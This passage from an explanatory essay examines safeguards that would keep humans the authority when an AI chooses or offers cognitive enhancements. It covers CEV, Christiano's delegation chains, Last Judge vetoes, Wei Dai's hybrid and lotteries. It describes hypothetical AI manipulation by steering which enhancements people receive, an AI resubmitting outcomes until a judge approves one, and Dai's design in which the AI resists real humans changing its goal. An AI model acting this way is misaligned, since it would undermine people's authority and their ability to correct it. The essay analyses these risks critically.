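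Armstrong pointed out another sign that the process might matter more than the person. If ten trillion sets of starting values each led to one of a thousand end points, the process would mostly determine where people finished. One reader saw nothing wrong with this, since a good search often leads from many starting points to a few good answers. That is fair if we have some reason to think the end points are good. But if the only reason is that the people who arrive there approve of them, the argument relies on self-ratification again.

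### No menu is neutral

An AI can't avoid these problems by declining to choose. If it offers Ruth nothing, she remains undecided, which has the same result as a no if uploading requires a clear yes. If it offers everything, it still has to decide what to offer first. A reader of Armstrong's essay noted that even someone who only wants to know more can't learn everything. The AI has to decide what to tell them and when, and a hundred heartwarming stories might leave them more caring than a hundred stories about people mistreating each other.

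Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices in CEV may have a huge effect on humanity's future, but he writes that a bird chirping outside their window may too. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a menu of enhancements with no influence. But it doesn't excuse every kind of influence, because the bird isn't singing in order to change the future. When all the available menus would affect Ruth, an AI can still avoid choosing one in order to steer her answer.

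Withholding an enhancement should meet the same standard as offering one. If the AI never offers anyone the finer sense of touch because making it is dangerous, it has influenced the verdict but not decided it. If it withholds that upgrade because people who have it tend to refuse uploading, it has decided part of their answer for them, even though it hasn't altered their brains.

Some would say that a superintelligence can't use this excuse, because it foresees the results too well. A human teacher who assigns one book before another rarely knows how the pupils will vote in twenty years. But suppose an AI knows that people will choose to leave biological life if it offers them one set of enhancements, and to stay if it offers another. If it offers the first because it is slightly cheaper, it has knowingly let a trivial saving settle the matter. It hasn't steered them, but it has let cost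 decide how they should improve themselves, without giving them a chance to answer that question.

Yudkowsky's rule for programmers is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may stop a CEV before it takes effect, but they may not adjust it until they like the result. The distinction holds only if they rarely use the switch, because someone who can stop and restart the process as often as they like can choose the result by rejecting every other answer.

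## What arrangements could keep humans the authority while they are enhanced?

Designers can decide who approves each change, who checks the result and who picks which enhancements the AI offers, although no menu of enhancements is neutral. They need to guard against two dangers. Ruth might change so much that she no longer speaks for the person the AI set out to serve, or the AI might choose her enhancements because of the verdict they lead to. A safeguard that works well against one danger may do nothing to prevent the other.

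### Small steps

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) builds a safeguard into the definition of the AI's goal. The definition describes an exact model of a human brain, living in a simulated world with a computer of unlimited power. The simulated person can take as long as they like, copy themselves, bring in other people and cautiously improve their own mind. They then output a number rating how well the AI has done, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. The AI never has to run the simulation, because it can reason about the likely result, just as people can estimate a sum without working it out.

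The simulated person receives nothing from the AI, so the AI can't give them a set of options to choose from. This protection weakens if the person tries to predict what the AI would do with each possible answer, because its plans then influence them. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

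A critic objected in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* that Christiano had only formalized a safe way of handing the work to human uploads. The critic would rather have scientists discover how human brains make decisions, idealize that procedure by its own standards, and give the AI the result, so that nobody would need enhancing. But someone would have to say what those standards were. In Christiano's version the simulated people decide that for themselves, which is an advantage if the aim is to keep humans the authority.

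By 2021, Christiano preferred to rely on what real people conclude. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to make an AI say honestly what it knows, describes a chain of delegates. Ruth, the person in the example, can't tell today whether the distant future looks good, but she can ask the AI about the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow. She picks the one she would most trust to decide next, preferring, for instance, a Ruth who has eaten to one who missed a meal. Tomorrow's Ruth chooses in the same way. After a very long chain, the last delegate judges what the AI should do now.

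The AI has to keep people safe, gather resources they can use later, and wait, and it can do this without knowing what that last Ruth will think. It can be fairly sure that she won't want to be powerless, whatever else she wants. Ruth may also delegate to someone other than her future self, even to a machine, if she thinks they would decide more wisely. Delegating protects her authority because the authority passes only to anyone or anything chosen by someone who already had it.

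Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each step could send the chain off course. They compare the chain to a bucket brigade and point out that ordinary life has the same weakness, since the choices people make today affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison with ordinary life is fair, but people normally change very little in a day, and an enhanced person might change much more.

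Suppose that Ruth's approval of a step is right 99 per cent of the time, that her mistakes are independent, and that no later self ever corrects one. The chance that she gets all of the first hundred steps right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

She would probably go wrong somewhere, even though she could hardly be more careful at any one step. Cutting each step in half wouldn't help by itself, because she would then have 200 steps to approve and would need to make mistakes half as often per step just to keep the same chance of success.

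Correction helps more. If later selves noticed and undid half of the mistakes, the figure would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. But a later Ruth would have to recognize the mistake using a mind that the mistake had shaped. And Christiano has acknowledged that people who realize something in their past went wrong may not want to report it, because the AI might then choose a different path on which they would never exist.

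Christiano has also suggested a way to score the whole chain. Every hour, the person looks at who they actually became and estimates how much of what they value was lost in the change. If the losses are l₁, l₂ and so on, and the final, much wiser person gives the AI's work a score of S, the AI's total is

(1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ) × S.

He multiplies the scores because adding them would let many good hours make up for one in which the AI killed the person and put a robot in their place. With multiplication, that hour's score of zero makes the total zero. But multiplication also compounds tiny losses. If Ruth lost a hundredth of one per cent every hour, only 42 per cent would be left after a year. An AI following the rule would have a strong reason to keep her exactly as she is, unless she counted growth as no loss in her hourly judgments.

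Christiano defended small steps in a comment on Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*. He agreed that people shouldn't trust a self merely because it approves of itself, but hoped they could avoid the problem by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". He thought this was most useful when people are too busy fending off catastrophe, or competing with one another, to work out what is good. A version of themselves without those pressures could probably decide better how to go on.

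Christiano thought that once a few steps had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, people would still face hard questions about which improvements are best, and the method would help little with those. Even the early steps could favour one side of a conflict, by shifting the balance of power within a group or among one person's competing desires. Carlsmith agreed that it would be reasonable to defer to a self reached by such steps, including on how to continue.

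An AI that needs Ruth's approval can still choose among the steps she would approve, as Armstrong showed with his seven selves. Christiano and colleagues' scheme removes one motive for steering her. The person who evaluates a possible future isn't the person living in it, so the AI gains nothing by making the people in that future easy to please. But they acknowledge that the evaluator may have different preferences from anyone who would live there.

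### A judge who hasn't changed

Another safeguard is to keep someone out of the process. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome the AI had extrapolated before the AI acted on it. The judge could only approve the outcome or veto it.

An unenhanced judge, or a panel of them, would keep some authority with people the AI hadn't altered. These judges could also notice changes that enhanced people couldn't see in themselves, as the spouses of Parkinson's patients can notice changes the patients miss. Because they could only say yes or no, they would have little chance to impose their own plans on everyone else.

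But Yudkowsky asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" A judge from 1800 could have blocked an improvement out of disgust. He suggests that even most American abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to such marriages.

Yudkowsky also gives a case that might be hard for a judge from our own time. In it, the extrapolated majority wants to let infants follow only their own wishes, so they never become human adults. The judge sees weeping parents and hears wise-sounding philosophical justifications, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

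His general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. For a judge, this means the AI should first show that it is better than its programmers at checking whether an AI works sensibly. He leaves open whether a judge would still be necessary after that. The rule is easier to apply to a computer program than to a verdict on biological life, since nobody has a known correct answer to check the verdict against.

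A judge's decision also depends on what the AI shows them. It could present the same outcome with a film of happy uploads or one of empty cities. Letting the AI try again after a rejection increases the risk that the judge will approve a bad outcome. If a judge mistakenly approved one bad outcome in twenty, an AI that could submit twenty different bad outcomes would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

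There may eventually be few suitable judges left, because if most people accept enhancement, those who refuse will be an unusual minority. Some will have refused because they already opposed whatever the enhanced were likely to want, so their veto could give one side of the argument permanent control. Letting them delay a decision would be less drastic. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently. Unenhanced people could similarly be allowed to postpone an irreversible change for ten years, during which the enhanced would have to explain it in terms the others could follow. This would fit Yudkowsky's view that it should be easier for others to stop humanity than to direct it.

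A delay wouldn't help if unenhanced people still didn't understand after ten years. They would have to choose between trusting people whose reasoning they couldn't follow and blocking something that might be very good.

### Real people now, idealized people later

Wei Dai, who worried that a well-meaning AI might corrupt human values, sketched a hybrid of real and idealized authority in 2018. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to what a group of idealized humans would conclude after long reflection. These might be uploads of ordinary people, together in a familiar and supportive virtual world where no powerful AI could manipulate them. Their environment, rather than any improvement to their brains, would make them safer than other humans.

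Working out what such a group would conclude might take far more computing power than an early AI has. So Dai would give the AI a hint that, for now, it can serve the idealized group by learning from real people. If the real people later became corrupted, the AI could stop relying on them and work out its aims from the idealized group directly.

This gives the AI a reason not to tamper with Ruth's values. Changing her might confuse the AI about what the idealized group would want, but it wouldn't change what they would want. So no amount of enhancement, however badly it went, could redefine the AI's goal.

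But the arrangement takes authority away from real people. Dai says the AI should resist any attempt by real humans to alter its ultimate goal, and should start protecting itself from them even before it can detect any corruption. Suppose a real population reflects for a century and concludes that the idealized group rests on a mistake. The AI might take their protest as evidence of corruption. They would be right to object, but would have no way to make the AI act on their objection.

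One researcher said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealized ones reasoning about it from somewhere safe. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, but quickly changed his mind when he voluntarily underwent it. Dai replied that the idealized humans could also choose to have such an experience, once they had found a safe way to do it. Unlike real people, they would never have to face a strange new experience before they were ready. The researcher accepted this.

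The reply works less well for uploading. The idealized humans in Dai's example are already uploads, so an AI that asks them whether people should leave biological life is consulting people who have left it. It could hide this from them, but then it would be deceiving the people it treats as its final authority. It could also model biological people in a safe biological world, but they would know no more about life as an upload than Ruth does.

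Others pointed out that the idealized people would be as vulnerable as anyone else if the AI took them out of their protected surroundings. They might be worse judges than real people if the AI's models of them were inaccurate. Dai himself has noted that they could become selfish and recommend what is good for simulated people instead of real ones. Whoever designs the safe world would also influence what people there conclude, through the choice of its books, neighbours and pace of life.

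### Several routes to the same question

An AI that answers honestly could still leave Ruth open to subtle influence. Christiano and colleagues expect their methods, if they work, to reveal that someone had kidnapped her neighbour and replaced him with a double, because she understands what that means. They don't expect the methods to detect a virus that slowly changes her values through mechanisms she has no concepts for and whose effects would look like chance to her.

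They suggest comparing her with the other people she might have become. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer sincerely decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and can't find anything wrong with how they reached this view. But beforehand, the viewer would have been equally happy to watch any of many other advertisements, and nearly all the versions of them who watched a different one think that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. The viewer's conclusion is so unusual among these versions that it reveals the manipulation, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

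If Ruth would have been equally happy with any of a thousand sets of enhancements, the AI could work out what she would decide after each one. If she would agree to uploading after only three of them, her yes deserves suspicion, because the choice of which enhancements to offer her may have steered her towards it.

The method depends on Ruth being indifferent among the routes and on an AI that can work out what would have happened on each. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether people could get reliable answers about this, particularly when the AI has to consider different choices by a rival that is also planning ahead. They describe the idea as their best guess and say it needs much more work.

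It can also mistake a rare success for manipulation. They imagine that people stay sane in only one kind of air and slowly go mad in any other without noticing. An AI that compared many atmospheres would find that most lead to madness, and might take the mad people's conclusions as correct. Their remedy is to give extra weight to conditions like those in which humans have always lived. This is sensible for air, but it counts against every substantial enhancement, because none resembles anything in human history. If one Ruth saw something true that 997 other versions of her had missed, the AI could not distinguish her from a Ruth who had been manipulated by an advertisement.

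Instead of imagining different routes, people could take them. One group might receive better memories, another might spend ten years in education, another might try uploading, and a fourth might stay as it is. Suppose that if leaving biological life is a good idea, each group has a 70 per cent chance of favouring it, and that if it is a bad idea, each has a 30 per cent chance. Someone who begins undecided and then hears that five independent groups all say yes should be about 98.6 per cent confident, because

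(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69,

which means their agreement is 69 times as likely if the idea is good.

If the AI chose all five routes because it predicted that they would lead to yes, the groups would have said yes whether the idea was good or bad. Their agreement is then no evidence, however many such routes there are, and the listener should stay at 50 per cent. If the AI chose four of the routes and people chose the fifth for themselves, only the fifth answer counts, and the listener should be 70 per cent confident.

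Keeping the groups independent would be hard. They would have to avoid persuading one another for years, and they might all use implants from the same designer. The uploads could also run so much faster that they controlled most of the economy before the ten years of education ended. If the groups disagreed, the AI would still need a way to decide among them, or a reason to wait.

### Who picks the menu

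The most direct remedy for authorship is to stop the AI from choosing which enhancements are on the menu. A lottery could easily choose them instead. Seven dice have 279,936 possible results, more than the 184,756 ways to offer Ruth ten enhancements out of twenty, so she could choose her own menu by rolling seven dice in public. Yudkowsky once joked that he would set an AI's random starting numbers by rolling thirteen dice, then auction them as the dice that decided humanity's fate. The serious point behind the joke is that people needn't fight over a choice nobody controls.

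The lottery would have to be drawn before the AI predicted where each menu leads, and nobody could be allowed to redraw it. But the AI might have designed all twenty enhancements, and if each one made people slightly more likely to vote yes, even a fair lottery would produce a yes. So the designers of the enhancements also must not know the question. One AI could develop ways to improve memory or attention without learning what people would later vote on, while a separate one prepared the vote. Medical researchers do something similar when they keep doctors from knowing which patients received a drug.

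It is difficult to hide the question from a superintelligence, which might guess it from very little information. Hiding it from a less capable system would be easier, but that system would produce worse enhancements.

Armstrong warns that an AI has a stronger incentive to interfere if it learns its values on the job, because its current values guide its actions while it is still learning. Designers could reduce this danger by having people settle the rules for choosing menus before the AI is given any work that depends on the verdict. But each later revision of those rules would give the AI another chance to interfere.

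Letting people choose their own enhancements respects their authority more than a lottery does. Ruth may have good reasons to want a better memory and no interest in a finer sense of touch. She should be able to get descriptions of an enhancement from several sources, including people who tried it and gave it up. Her choices would reflect what she already cares about, which makes the verdict more her own but may also make it narrower, since people seldom ask for help understanding the side they disagree with.

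### Slow changes that wear off

A bad menu of enhancements would do less harm if the enhancements came slowly and people could reverse them. Going slowly gives friends time to notice that someone has changed, and lets later volunteers learn from earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues think that if AIs could agree with each other to change the world slowly, this would help protect people from unfamiliar conditions that might derail their thinking.

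An enhanced person may never want to go back, so the enhancement could lapse by default. Ruth's implant might switch itself off for one month every year, and the AI would turn it on again only if the unenhanced Ruth asked. She could read her notes from the past eleven months to see what her enhanced self had decided and whether she still agreed. This would let the original Ruth say no, which galaxy Joe's predecessor could do only because galaxy Joe was imaginary.

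With the implant off, Ruth would not be quite her original self, since she would remember much of what she had thought while enhanced. The month without it might also be miserable. After a year of understanding things she could no longer follow, she might ask for the implant back out of grief or boredom, so her request would be weak evidence that it had improved her judgment. If uploading had destroyed her brain, an engineer could at best run an earlier copy of her and ask it, and the copy would have its own interest in not being switched off again.

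Delay also harms people who are dying, because they can't wait decades for others to finish reflecting. Those who enhance themselves quickly may also gain power over those who don't, and then what the cautious people conclude would hardly matter. Christiano and colleagues consider it a priority that people who grow slowly can stay competitive and relevant. That would probably require their AIs to protect them, or an agreement that binds everyone.

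### What AI developers have promised

Some developers have already published rules on how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says the model should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should suspect that something has gone wrong. The constitution allows Claude to let people depend on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it.

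That standard works well for code, because the person would say much the same before and after thinking about it. But it doesn't settle what to do about an enhancement that changes how someone reflects. Ruth might reject an implant on reflection today and endorse it on reflection once she has it. The disclosure rule has the same gap as Christman's test. An AI could tell Ruth exactly which enhancements it had chosen and why, and the enhanced Ruth might gladly approve.

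OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, comes closer to addressing the problem of the menu. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and it counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. The same principle would forbid an AI to choose the menu of enhancements to get a yes. It wouldn't apply to an AI that had no agenda and offered the cheapest enhancements first, even if those happened to determine the humans' answer.

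Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its own ethical judgment, so that appropriate people can correct the model or shut it down even when it disagrees. This protects human authority, at least over the AI itself, but the people with most of that power work for the company, and they take advice from AI too. Both companies wrote these rules for models that mostly talk and write. A rule that permits sound arguments and forbids psychological tricks gives little guidance on a drug that improves attention.

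### Enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and Soares would enhance humans before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and urge humanity to find ways of making people more intelligent, in the hope that much smarter researchers could solve AI alignment, which they think present researchers can't solve.

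Under this proposal, people would enhance themselves before building a superintelligence, so it couldn't choose their enhancements. This deals with authorship more completely than any lottery. With judgment improved by their own methods, people could decide for themselves what the AI should serve. They might also be better able to tell whether it was steering them.

The main objection is that enhancement would take too long. If parents selected an embryo next year for genes that predict intelligence, the child would be about 25 in the early 2050s. Genetic changes large enough to matter would need years of testing first, and nobody has a comparable treatment for adults. The halt might therefore have to last for decades, and every country able to build a superintelligence would have to observe it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the world needs the halt anyway if nobody knows how to build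 a superintelligence safely.

The enhancements could be dangerous too. A genetic change might affect someone's personality in ways that don't appear until adulthood, and an embryo can't consent to the experiment. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee better values. Some enhanced people might use their intelligence to build a superintelligence sooner, and a few of them would be enough to break the halt. Solving alignment wouldn't give them the right to decide a superintelligence's goals for everyone else, just as expertise doesn't earn Estlund's economists extra votes.

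Somebody would still choose the enhancements, and it might be parents, companies or governments. C. S. Lewis feared this kind of power of one generation over the next. Human choosers would be much worse than a superintelligence at predicting what their choices would lead people to believe, which limits how far they could steer those beliefs. But a crash programme would probably use the best AI available to find the relevant genes and design the treatments, and the less the scientists understood of its work, the more of the original problem would return.

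The table sets each arrangement against the two dangers.

| Arrangement | Does it keep the authority with the right people? | Does it stop the AI from writing the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Small approved steps | Partly. Each self chooses the next, but errors build up. | Hardly. The AI can choose among steps people would approve. |
| Sealed simulation (2012) | Partly. The authority is a simulated person, not a living one. | Yes, while the simulation takes nothing from the AI. |
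| Unenhanced judges | Yes, if they can understand what they are judging. | Partly. They can block a verdict but may not see that the AI steered it. |
| Dai's hybrid | Partly. It guards against corrupted people by overruling them. | Mostly, but the designers of the safe world gain influence. |
| Several groups | No. It shows how far the groups differ, not who should decide. | Yes, if people choose at least some of the routes. |
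| Lotteries and blind design | No. A fair menu can still change someone completely. | Yes, if the designers can't guess the question. |
| Enhancements that lapse | Yes, while there is a former self to return to. | Partly. People can undo a steered change if they notice it. |
| Developers' present rules | Partly. They protect oversight by people at the companies. | Partly. They forbid deliberate steering in conversation. |
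| Enhancing people first | No. The enhanced may still not speak for everyone else. | Yes for a superintelligence, but not for the humans or weaker AIs involved. |
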